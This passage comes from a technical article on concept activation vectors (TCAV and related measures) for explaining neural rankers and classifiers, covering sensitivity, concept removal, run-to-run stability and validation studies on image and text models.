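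Moving all documents the same distance along v can now change their order. At first, the guide scores 0.99 and the article 0.65. After both move 4 units, the guide scores 0.95 and the article 0.98.

Much software computes cosine similarity by scaling every embedding to length one and then taking a dot product. An analyst who uses the scaled embeddings therefore takes the gradient of a dot product, as in the earlier case. Both documents then have a sensitivity of 0.89, and the TCAV score is 1 again. The ranker and its scores are the same, but the analyst takes the gradient at a different point. An explanation should therefore specify whether it uses the embeddings from before or after scaling.

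The scaled embeddings are convenient for measuring contributions because the parts still add up to the difference in scores. The guide leads by 0.34, with the concept contributing 0.63 and everything else −0.29. The unscaled version is more realistic for measuring sensitivity, because a step along v from a scaled embedding usually gives a point whose length isn't one, and the ranker never places a document there.

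### Cross-encoders and the last layer

The simplest cross-encoders end with a linear scoring head, which calculates w·a + b from the final activation a, with fixed weights w and a constant b. The gradient with respect to a is w, so the sensitivity to a concept vector v is w·v for every query and document, and the TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove the same result for classifiers with a linear final step. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, ran the TCAV tool in the Captum library on 13 skin-image classifiers, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A linear head produces such scores even when the concept barely matters. If w·v is 0.001, for example, the TCAV score is 1. A slightly different vector might give −0.001 and a score of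 0, which is one reason analysts retrain the vector many times and apply significance tests.

The sensitivity at a cross-encoder's last layer is the same for every query, so it is less informative than the sensitivity at a dual encoder's document embedding, which varies with the query. The concept contribution is still useful because the activations depend on the query. If w·v is 2 and the guide's activation lies 1.5 further along v than the article's for one query, the concept adds 3 to the guide's lead. If it lies 0.5 less far along v than the article's for another query, the concept reduces the lead by 1.

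Language models that answer "yes" or "no" are similar. Each of the two logits is usually the dot product of the last activation and a fixed weight vector, so the difference between them has a constant gradient if the analyst reads the activation after the model's final normalisation step. If the analyst instead uses p, the probability of "yes", the sensitivity is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.11 at p = 0.88. The sign and the TCAV score stay the same, but the sensitivity shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

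Other cross-encoders have a nonlinear head. Aslam and colleagues faced this problem with RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify comments. Its standard head applies a nonlinear function before the final weights, so they took the activation after that function.

At earlier layers, the gradient passes through the rest of the network, and the sensitivity varies between inputs. Suppose the remaining layers multiply two activations. One measures how much the document reads like instructions, and the other is 1 for "how do I" questions and −1 for all other queries. The sensitivity to the first activation equals the second, so it is positive for "how do I" questions and negative otherwise. If 70 of 100 pairs contain a "how do I" question, the TCAV score is 0.7. The last layer cannot show this kind of dependence on the query, which analysts of rankers want to find.

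Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that scores of this kind were more extreme in layers closer to the output of an image network. They attribute this to the rest of the network being closer to linear from those layers on. A concept that scores 0.98 near the output and 0.7 in the middle therefore doesn't necessarily matter more near the output.

### Can the last layer stand in for earlier ones?

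Measuring a concept's influence at the last layer takes less computation because the analyst needs one dot product instead of a gradient for every input. Aslam and colleagues propose using the last layer as a stand-in for the layers just before it, and their implementation cut computing time by 13% to 32% on three image networks.

The test of this idea used TCAV scores for 28 concepts in three image networks and RoBERTa. Agreement between two layers is 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. An agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average. If the last layer gives only 0 or 1 and the earlier layer always gives 0.5, the agreement is 0.5, so values around 0.5 are no better than an uninformative score would produce.

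With mean-difference vectors, the agreement in the image networks was above 0.75 for 38 of the 48 combinations of network, dataset and layer (up to four layers back). Agreement didn't simply decline with distance. In a DenseNet network trained on photographs of faces, it was 0.20 one layer back, which means that the two layers mostly gave opposite results, but 0.999 two layers back.

In RoBERTa, the mean-difference vectors agreed perfectly at all five layers tested, whereas SVM vectors reached only 0.44 to 0.70. This result is the closest to text ranking, but it comes from an easy case. The model separated toxic comments from harmless ones, and the concepts were "insult", "obscene" and "neutral". An insult makes a comment toxic almost regardless of what else it contains, so the sign should be the same for nearly every input at every layer.

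Aslam and colleagues tested only classifiers, and a ranker's concepts may behave less uniformly. In the example with "how do I" questions, the earlier layer has a TCAV score of 0.7 and the last layer can only give 0 or 1, so the agreement cannot exceed 0.7. The last layer can stand in for the earlier one when a concept pushes nearly all scores the same way, but not when the concept's effect depends on the query. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also cautions that concept vectors from different layers can affect the network differently, even when they are learned from the same examples. For a cross-encoder, it is safer to check at least one earlier layer across several types of query.

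### Using the size of the effect

TCAV measures how often a concept pushes the score up, but an analyst may care more about how much it changes the score. If nine documents have a sensitivity of 0.1 and one has −5, the TCAV score is 0.9 but the average sensitivity is −0.41. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could use the size of the sensitivities instead of the sign.

The size of the sensitivity is hard to interpret without a scale, because a step of length one along v may be tiny compared with the spread of documents in that direction, or far larger than any real difference between them. One solution is to multiply the sensitivity by the distance between the averages of the concept and comparison sets. In a dot-product ranker with a mean-difference vector, this product is the difference between the two sets' average scores, so it has the same units as the ranking scores.

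Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, use size in another way. They studied a network that detects tumours in tissue images, and their concepts were measurements such as the area of cell nuclei. Instead of separating two sets of examples, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations and used its direction as the concept vector. For text, the measurement could be sentence length or a formality rating from 1 to 5. Their score is

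R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities),

where R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. The first factor reduces the score of a concept that the activations barely encode.

The second factor depends more on how consistent the sensitivities are than on how large they are. If every sensitivity doubles, the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the score stays the same. If all sensitivities are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. This happens for a single query in a dot-product dual encoder and at the last layer before a linear head. The score can still be used across many queries in a dual encoder, or at earlier layers of a cross-encoder.

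### Taking a longer step

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and a larger change in the same direction can have the opposite effect. Suppose a score depends on formality x as −(x − 2)², which peaks at 2. For a document at 1.5, the sensitivity is 1, so slightly more formal wording raises the score. But raising the document's formality to 3.5 lowers its score from −0.25 to −2.25.

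Pfau and colleagues' method, robust CAV, takes the long step directly. It adds α times the unit-length concept vector to the activation, runs the rest of the network, and subtracts the original output from the new one. They used α = 10 and suggest choosing a step that changes the predicted probability by between 0.001 and 0.1. For a ranker, a natural step length is the distance between the two example sets, because it takes a document from typical comparison text to typical concept text. In a dot-product dual encoder, the longer step gives no extra information, since the score always changes by α(q·v). It can matter with cosine similarity and inside a cross-encoder.

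One test compared robust CAV with TCAV on images of lymph-node tissue. The researchers raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed, which gave the image's true sensitivity to contrast. They checked how often each method correctly ordered pairs of images by this sensitivity. At one early layer, robust CAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV's sensitivity ordered 45%, slightly worse than guessing. At three later layers, robust CAV ordered 83% to 91% correctly and TCAV 68% to 70%.

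Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to the failure of the gradient's straight-line approximation, but their check of step sizes makes this doubtful. With a step of only 0.1, which is close to what a gradient measures, robust CAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly at the early layer. The average change in the prediction also grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 at a step of 0.1 to 0.002 at a step of 10, as it would in a nearly linear network. The gap may instead come from how they scored TCAV. They describe its scoring function as a cosine similarity, which would discard the gradient's length, and that length helps determine which images are most sensitive. The experiment supports measuring the actual change in the output, but it doesn't show that long steps are much better than short ones.

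### Removing the concept

Sensitivity describes how a score would change if a document had more of the concept. To measure how much the concept already contributes to the score, the analyst can remove it and compare the scores. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* why these two measurements differ. A high sensitivity shows that the gradient points along the concept vector, but moving in that direction might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

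Integrated conceptual sensitivity adds up the sensitivity along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one, then multiplies the sum by the distance between them along the concept vector v. When the two activations differ only along v, the result is the output with the concept minus the output without it, which the analyst can compute with two runs through the later layers and no gradients.

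The simplest way to remove a concept is to subtract the activation's component along v, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does to explain why an image classifier prefers one class to another. In the tax example, this moves the guide's activation to (0, 1) and the article's to (0, 4). The guide's score falls from 7 to 1, and the article's falls from 6 to 4. The guide loses 4 more than the article, which equals the concept contribution.

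Besides zero, Schrouff and colleagues use the classifier's boundary as a baseline, moving the activation to where the concept is neither present nor absent. In the example, the midpoint along the mean-difference direction is 2.5. With both documents moved to that point, the guide scores 6 and the article scores 9. The guide has now lost 1 and the article has gained 3, so the contributions to the individual scores differ from before, but the article still leads by 3. In a dot-product ranker, the choice of baseline cancels out when the analyst compares two documents, so the concept's contribution to a gap is more reliable than its contribution to a single score.

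This does not hold for cosine similarity. If the analyst subtracts the component along v from the unscaled embeddings and the ranker recalculates the cosine, the guide at (0, 1) and the article at (0, 4) point in the same direction and tie at 0.45. The sum of parts in the scaled embeddings put the article ahead by 0.29. Removal shortens the guide's embedding much more than the article's, and the new cosine does not reflect that difference.

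When concept vectors are not at right angles, their contributions overlap and can't simply be added. Suppose a second concept, formality, had the vector (0.71, 0.71). Instructions would contribute 4 to the guide's lead and formality −1.5, for a sum of 2.5. But the two vectors span the whole space, so together they should account for exactly the guide's lead, which is only 1. *Contrastive Concept Importance* therefore removes several concepts jointly, by subtracting everything in the space they span. This gives the right total, but not each concept's share.

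Shapley values, which come from game theory, can divide the total by averaging each concept's effect over every order in which the concepts could be added. Instructions add 4 when they come first and 2.5 when they come second, so their share is 3.25. Formality adds −1.5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second, so its share is −2.25. The two shares add up to the lead of 1. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a measure of this kind, ConceptSHAP, which gives each concept in a set a share of the credit for how well the set accounts for a classifier's predictions.

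Yeh and colleagues also describe the causal concept effect, which is measured by changing the input instead of the activation. For a ranker, it is the average score of documents with the concept minus the average score of the same documents without it. Cao's rewrites of Wikipedia passages in different styles come close to this design. The causal concept effect does not depend on a concept vector, so it is a useful check on one. Its weakness is that the rewriting must change only the concept.

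### Measuring changes in the order

All of these measures are in units of the score, but users see the order of the documents. To measure the effect on the order, the analyst can remove the concept from every document, sort the list again and compare the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of document pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

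With a third document, C, at (1, 3), the scores in the tax example are 7, 6 and 5, so the order is A, B, C. Without the concept, the scores are 1, 4 and 3, and the order becomes B, C, A. One of the three pairs keeps its order and two swap, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

Tau changes by the same amount whether two documents swap places at the top or at positions 99 and 100, and it doesn't show whether the new order is better. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) addresses both problems if people have judged how relevant each document is. It divides each document's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds the results, and divides the total by the highest value any order could achieve. If only the guide is relevant, removing the concept moves it from first to third and lowers nDCG from 1 to 1 / log₂(4), or 0.5, so the concept helped the ranker. If only the article had been relevant,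 the removal would have raised nDCG from 0.63 to 1, showing that the ranker's preference for the concept was harmful.

Rank measures can miss effects. If a concept adds 4 to the score of a document that leads by 10, removing it changes neither tau nor nDCG. Rank measures can also exaggerate small effects when scores are nearly tied, so it makes sense to report the change in score as well. Studies that alter a ranker's activations also use score changes. For example, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) divides the change by the difference in score between two versions of a document.

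## Whether repeated runs give the same answer

All of these measures depend on a concept vector, which changes whenever the analyst draws new comparison passages. If the measured influence of a concept also changes, a single run is weak evidence about the ranker.

### The original safeguard

To deal with this, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for a concept, each against a different random set, and calculate a TCAV score for each. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, a score they take to mean no influence. They also tighten the significance threshold with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, and report only concepts that pass.

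The test statistic is

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √runs).

Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 10 runs, t is about 0.6, which is far from significant. After 500 runs it is 4.5, a value that would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The effect is equally small in both cases. The analyst chooses the number of runs, and with enough of them almost any concept will pass, because the test only checks whether the mean is exactly 0.5.

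*Explaining Explainability*, by Nicolson and colleagues, uses a better baseline, which is a set of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. It compares these with 30 vectors for the concept, using Welch's t-test and a threshold of p < 0.01. This guards against cases where the scores of meaningless vectors don't average 0.5, but it has the same weakness, that a small difference can become significant if enough vectors are trained. If the mean scores are 0.52 and 0.50 and both standard deviations are 0.1, t is 0.8 with 30 vectors in each group and 3.2 with 500.

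The TCAV score for one query can only be 0 or 1 in a dot-product dual encoder or at the last layer before a ranker's linear head. If eight of ten runs give 1 and two give 0, t is 2.25, just short of the usual 5% threshold of 2.26. If all ten give 1, the standard deviation is zero and t is undefined, even though the sensitivity may be tiny in every run. Reporting the mean and spread of the sensitivities themselves is more informative in these cases.

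### What more comparison examples can fix

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the first mathematical analysis of how many runs are enough and how large each comparison set should be. It measures a vector's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries across runs. When the concept set stays fixed and the analyst draws N random comparison examples, this variability falls as 1/N, so ten times as many examples reduce it tenfold.

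When the vector is a difference of averages, its variance falls as 1/N, by the ordinary rule for the variance of an average. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression as N grows, under several conditions, including that the random examples surround the average of the concept set on every side. Concept sensitivity is the dot product of the vector with a gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

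The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all as the number of comparison examples, N, grows, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a sensitivity would settle at 1 with unlimited comparison examples, and its standard deviation across runs is 0.5 at N = 100. About 2% of runs then give the wrong sign. At N = 400 the standard deviation is 0.25, and almost no runs give the wrong sign. But if the sensitivity would settle at exactly 0, half the runs give a positive sign at any N. A sensitivity that would settle at 0.01 is nearly as bad in practice, because getting the sign right in 98% of runs would take about a million comparison examples.

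Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. In an image classifier, some pictures in a class may be borderline while the rest have a stable sign, so the score changes by only part of its range. In a dot-product ranker, all documents share one sensitivity per query, so a value near zero makes the score for the whole list jump between 0 and 1, giving it the largest variance possible in that range.

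They tested the theory with 10 to 300 comparison examples, training 50 vectors at each size and repeating the whole procedure ten times. The image experiments used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a network called ResNet-50. The text experiments used positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT classifier of film reviews. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however large N gets. The curves imply the following standard deviations for the TCAV score of a single run, with the earlier of two layers first:

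| Data and method | 10 comparison examples | 300 comparison examples |
|---|---|---|
| Images, logistic regression | 0.07 and 0.09 | 0.04 and 0.03 |
| Text, logistic regression | 0.19 and 0.24 | 0.09 and 0.15 |
| Images, difference of averages | 0.07 and 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
| Text, difference of averages | 0.13 and 0.21 | 0.03 and 0.04 |

With logistic regression, the text scores were much less stable than the image scores. At the later text layer, one run could easily give 0.5 and the next 0.7, even with 300 comparison examples. The networks and concepts also differed, so the difference in stability may not be due to text itself.

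Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the remaining variance largely to borderline points. Their text results suggest that, at least for logistic regression, another cause is that the vector had nearly stopped improving. Between 10 and 300 comparison examples, its variability fell by a factor of only four to five, although a 1/N rule predicts 30. With the difference of averages, the vector's variability fell by a factor of 30, and the variance of the TCAV score fell by a factor of 20 to 30. Changing how the vector was computed therefore removed most of the instability in this experiment. Borderline points could still contribute, since the two methods produce different directions and may leave different inputs near zero.

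For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of averages with as many comparison examples as the computing budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend several runs with modest comparison sets, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.05. They add that analysts need to recheck the numbers for every new network or layer.

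All these runs reuse the same concept passages, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation that comes from choosing those passages. When the vector is a difference of averages, Schnoor and colleagues give its full variance as the variance of the comparison embeddings divided by their number, plus the variance of the concept embeddings divided by theirs. If both kinds of embedding vary equally and there are 30 concept passages, going from 30 to 3,000 comparison passages cuts the variance between repeated runs by a factor of 100 but only about halves the full variance. An analyst should therefore resample the concept passages too. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets generally made the vectors more stable for both images and text, though they warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

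### Replacing the vote with a probability

Schnoor and colleagues' method, α-TCAV, tackles the all-or-nothing vote directly. Instead of 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 for any other, each input counts as

Φ(α × sensitivity),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It equals 0.5 at zero, and approaches 1 for large positive values and 0 for large negative ones. With α = 2, sensitivities of 0.05 and −0.05 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0, while a sensitivity of 1 still counts as 0.98. If a new comparison set moves a sensitivity from 0.05 to −0.05, the vote changes by 0.08 instead of by 1. Raising α brings the score closer to ordinary TCAV, and lowering it towards zero brings every vote closer to 0.5.

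A fixed α is hard to justify because its effect depends on the units of the ranking score. Schnoor and colleagues instead set α for each input, using the standard error of its sensitivity, which is how much the sensitivity would vary if the analyst drew new examples. They recommend two settings:

- α = 1 / standard error. The vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior opinion about its size.
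- α = 1 / (standard error × √(s − 1)). The score then has the same expected value as the average of s ordinary runs that divide the examples among them.

In a dot-product ranker with a mean-difference vector, the first setting amounts to applying Φ to the t statistic for the gap between the two sets' average scores. If each set has 100 passages, the concept passages average 6.5, the comparison passages average 6.0, and both have a standard deviation of 2, then the gap is 0.5 and its standard error is 0.28, so t is 1.77. The first setting gives Φ(1.77), or 0.96. The second, with s = 5, halves t before applying Φ, which gives 0.81, while ordinary TCAV gives 1.

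This leads to a disagreement with Wenkmann and Garreau over how to use a limited number of examples. Suppose the true sensitivity is twice its standard error when all the examples go into one vector. That vector has the right sign 98% of the time. If the analyst splits the examples among five vectors, each standard error grows by a factor of √5, and each vector has the right sign only 81% of the time. The expected average of the five runs is therefore 0.81. Splitting makes the score of a neutral concept more stable but makes a real effect look weaker. The second setting of α-TCAV has the same expected value of 0.81 with one vector, and its variance is no higher than that of the five runs and about a third lower when the true sensitivity is zero. The first setting gives 0.92 on average, between the 0.81 of the split runs and the 0.98 of the single hard vote.

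They tested this on photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten species, and with 40, 160 or 400 examples per vector. For each combination they redrew the examples 250 times. Scores from ordinary TCAV varied most, while those from the second setting varied least and closely tracked the average of five split runs. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed between methods, so smoothing mainly affected how certain a score looked.

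The argument for a single vector is strongest when examples are scarce. Comparison passages for a ranker are usually plentiful, since an analyst can draw a new full-sized set from the collection for every run. The argument does apply to concept passages, which are scarce. Dividing 60 of them among five runs would leave 12 for each vector.

The first setting also shares a weakness with the t-test. A vote of 0.96 means the sensitivity is probably positive, but it could still be small. With 10,000 passages in each set instead of 100, a gap of only 0.05 between the average scores would give the same vote, so the analyst still has to report the gap.

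### Layers, related concepts and position

Even a vector that hardly changes between runs can give a misleading score. Nicolson and colleagues studied three reasons, mostly in image networks.

The answer depends on the layer. Researchers added a concept vector to the activations at one layer, ran the network forward to a later layer, and compared the result with adding the later layer's own concept vector directly. The two can match for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the vector. Common operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, break this condition. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the mismatch was smaller than for random vectors, but it remained even when the researchers adjusted the later vector to minimize it. They suspect that different layers represent different parts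 of a concept. When they generated pictures to match a "car" vector, the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced whole sections of cars.

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In a network trained on drawings of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative one at the next, although held-out accuracy was above 93% at every layer. For 23% of the 690 combinations of concept and class tested in that network, at least a quarter of the layers scored on the opposite side of the random baseline from the rest. The same was true of 14% of 96 combinations in ResNet-50. The proposed remedy is to test several layers. For a ranker, this matters most inside a cross-encoder.

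A second problem is entanglement, where the vector for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on two versions of the drawings. In the first, any shape could be any colour, and in the second, only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first network, but "red" also had high scores in the second. The second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so they conclude that it probably doesn't use redness and that the score is misleading. This is plausible but not certain, because every red shape in that version was a triangle, and a network could use colour as evidence without making mistakes.

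To check whether concepts are entangled, an analyst can calculate the cosine similarity between their vectors and compare it with the expected value. In a network where only triangles could be red, the similarity between "red" and "triangle" was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, it was nearly as high as between two vectors for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". For a text ranker, the analyst could compare "written as instructions" with "addresses the reader as you". If the two vectors nearly coincide, the analyst cannot separate a high score for one from a high score for the other.

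The third problem is that a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the training pictures. In a convolutional image network, the activations form a grid, and the vector has separate entries for each place in it. A vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left therefore represents "stripes on the left". For the class "striped triangles on the left", such a vector had a high TCAV score, while one for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. Nicolson and colleagues plot the size of the vector's entries at each place in the grid to show this dependence. When the concept appears mostly on one side of the pictures, they suggest adding mirrored copies.

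A token's position in a text corresponds to a place in an image network's grid. If the analyst joins the activations of all tokens into one long list, the concept vector has separate entries for the first token, the second and so on, as in an image network. Pooling removes these separate entries, but position may still matter because a transformer uses it when calculating each token's vector. Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in an image transformer, where TCAV scores differed between left and right, though much less than in a convolutional network. Plotting the grid did not work for that transformer, and it can't be done for a pooled text embedding, which has no grid.

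An analyst can also test whether a vector depends on where the concept appears in a passage. If every passage in the concept set opens with "To apply, follow these steps", the vector may represent only instructions at the start of a document. The analyst can move the instructions to the middle or end of the same passages, train a vector on each version, and compare the vectors and their sensitivities. If they differ, the concept set should include instructions in all positions, or the analyst should report the positions as separate concepts.

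### Choosing comparison examples to get a result

Random comparison sets differ only by chance, but the analyst chooses the collection they come from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors*, an earlier paper by the α-TCAV team, that this rather arbitrary choice can strongly affect the vector. To illustrate the risk, they designed an attack on TCAV. For each of three classes of small photographs, they picked a sign, positive or negative, and searched for a vector that produced as few sensitivities of that sign as possible. By picking different signs, they could push the same network's TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

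The paper presents this attack as a worst case. The attack works on activations inside the network, so using it in practice would still require real pictures that produce suitable activations. It therefore does not show how much ordinary choices of comparison data distort scores.

In a dot-product ranker with a mean-difference vector, someone could manipulate the result much more simply by choosing comparison passages that score higher for the query than the concept passages do. In the earlier example with the query (2, 1), the instruction passages, centred on (4, 1), scored 9 on average and the comparison passages 3, which gave a sensitivity of 2. If the comparison passages instead come from a collection about tax returns, with an average embedding of (5, 2), their average score is 12. The sensitivity then becomes −2.1 and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0, although the ranker, the query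 and the concept passages are unchanged.

Repeated runs would not expose this, because every new sample from the tax collection would give roughly the same average and so the same negative sign. An analyst might choose that collection without bad intent, to match the topic of the query. Analysts who report a TCAV score should therefore state where the comparison passages came from and repeat the test with passages from other sources.

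### Stable but wrong

Agreement between runs makes it unlikely that a score is due to chance, but it doesn't show that the vector represents the concept in its label. For example, Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 vectors for each medical concept in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the scores for irregular features were high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

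The similarities between the vectors cast doubt on this result. When the comparison pictures lacked the feature, the vector for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity with only one other concept, its opposite, irregular blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two vectors shared comparison pictures. With random comparison pictures, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. They concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the medical concepts.

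More data doesn't solve this kind of problem. In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues checked the scores against a direction calculated by comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species. The tested vectors came from birds of all species together, so they partly reflected which species tend to have the attribute. As the number of examples grew from 40 to 400, the scores became more stable, but for some of the smoothed versions the error measured against the within-species direction rose slightly, because the vectors were settling on a direction that mixed the attribute with species.

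## Tests on image and text classifiers

Researchers can tell that a stable score is wrong only if they know the right answer from another source. They can get that answer by training a network so that they control how much it relies on the concept, or by changing the concept in the input and measuring how the output changes.

### Captions of known reliability

Kim and colleagues took the first approach. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In the cleanest version of the data, the caption always named the object. In the noisier versions, they replaced a set share of the captions, such as 30%, with random words like "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

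To find out whether each network relied on the object or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. Accuracy would stay high if the network could recognise the object itself and fall if it had depended on the caption. They then trained two kinds of concept vector for each class, one from pictures of the object and one from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

The TCAV scores agreed with the test results. For cabs, every network relied more on the object than on the caption and had a high score for the object. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the score for the object both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

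Kim and colleagues judge this match from graphs and don't measure how close it is. Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of what the network relies on. A network might recognise cabs well from the object alone but give the caption more weight when there is one. It would still do well on pictures without captions, so the test would wrongly indicate that it relied on the object. The concepts were also unusually easy. A vector learned from pictures of cabs lies close to what the network was trained to detect, whereas "written as instructions" is at most a secondary influence on a ranker's score.

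Fifty online workers each saw pictures with saliency maps from the same networks and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against using those maps for this purpose, but it does not directly compare the two methods, because no workers saw TCAV scores, which people might also misread.

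The rest of the original evidence comes from networks in which each concept's true importance is unknown. In two standard image classifiers, "red" mattered for fire engines, "Siberian husky" for dogsleds and "female" for aprons. At one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the significance test rejected the result.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a sign more typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want the network to rely less on that sign. The high score for that sign fits the errors, but nobody changed the sign in the images to see whether the grade changed.

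### Skin-cancer classifiers with a known target

Rahman and colleagues applied a stricter test to skin-cancer classifiers. They trained networks to detect one visible feature of a skin lesion, such as its blood vessels, and checked whether an explanation method would identify that feature among seven candidates from a dermatologists' checklist. Most of the pictures had no expert labels, so a separate model estimated how strongly each one showed each feature.

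Their first attempt shows that an answer key can be wrong. To build a detector for a bluish-white veil over the lesion, they trained a network to separate the quarter of pictures with the highest veil estimates from the quarter with the lowest. But almost no pictures had a veil, with only 41 of 33,126 estimated at 0.5 or more. The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the network could learn to detect vessels instead. TCAV still ranked the veil as the most important feature and passed the test, because the concept set came from the same estimates as the training labels and had the same flaw.

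For the next attempt, they paired each picture that strongly showed a feature with one that hardly showed it but was similar in the other six features. The two pictures in a pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.16 in any other. They did this for blood vessels, pigment network, pigmentation and scar-like areas. For each of these four features, they trained three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which made 16 networks with a known target.

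The researchers compared TCAV with two other methods. One uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce a lesion with a chosen strength of each feature. They generated the same lesion with one feature raised from 0 to 1, kept the random starting noise and the other six settings fixed, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. The other method is a plain linear regression on real pictures, which predicts the classifier's output from the estimated features and the average colour, and selects the feature with the largest weight.

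| Method | Targets found | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum's default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Linear regression | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the average rank correlation between results from networks of the same design that started from different random weights. A value of 1 means the method ordered the effects identically in each network.

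The researchers' version of TCAV found the target in 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and in none of the four vision transformers. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of its weak performance to the linear head after the last layer, which forces every score to 0 or 1. That cannot be the main reason, because the convolutional networks have the same problem and TCAV mostly succeeded on them.

A mismatch between token positions may better explain the transformers' results. A vision transformer treats patches of the picture as tokens, and the standard version computes its answer from one extra summary token. The researchers learned their concept vectors from the average over all tokens, but at the last layer only the summary token affects the output. They therefore applied a vector learned mostly from patches to a token that may encode the feature differently. Four of the eight settings for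 each network used the last layer, and TCAV had to succeed in six, so failing at that layer was enough to fail the test. Learning concept vectors from averaged token activations would create the same mismatch in a cross-encoder that scores from [CLS].

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which contain nothing to learn. TCAV's largest effect for this network was still 83% as large as its typical largest effect for the real melanoma classifiers. This can happen because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities. With generated pictures, the figure was 2%, but it rose to 47% after adjustment for how little this network's outputs varied. They then trained 17 more such networks, and 4 of the 18 would have passed the generated-picture test as pigmentation detectors. Identifying the right feature is therefore weaker evidence for a method than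 it seems, unless the effect is also clearly larger than in networks trained on shuffled labels.

Linear regression found all 16 targets under favorable conditions. It goes wrong mainly when features occur together, and the matched pairs had removed most of that overlap. In the real melanoma classifiers, where features do overlap, regression disagreed with the method that uses generated pictures, which had also found all 16 targets. Regression gave blood vessels the largest weight in all six classifiers. In the generated pictures, increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma output by 2.77 on average, while increasing blood vessels raised it by only 0.29.

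The generator may be partly responsible, because its settings were not independent. Turning up blood vessels also weakened the pigment network. A later analysis suggested that such side effects hid part of the classifiers' response to vessels.

### Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time

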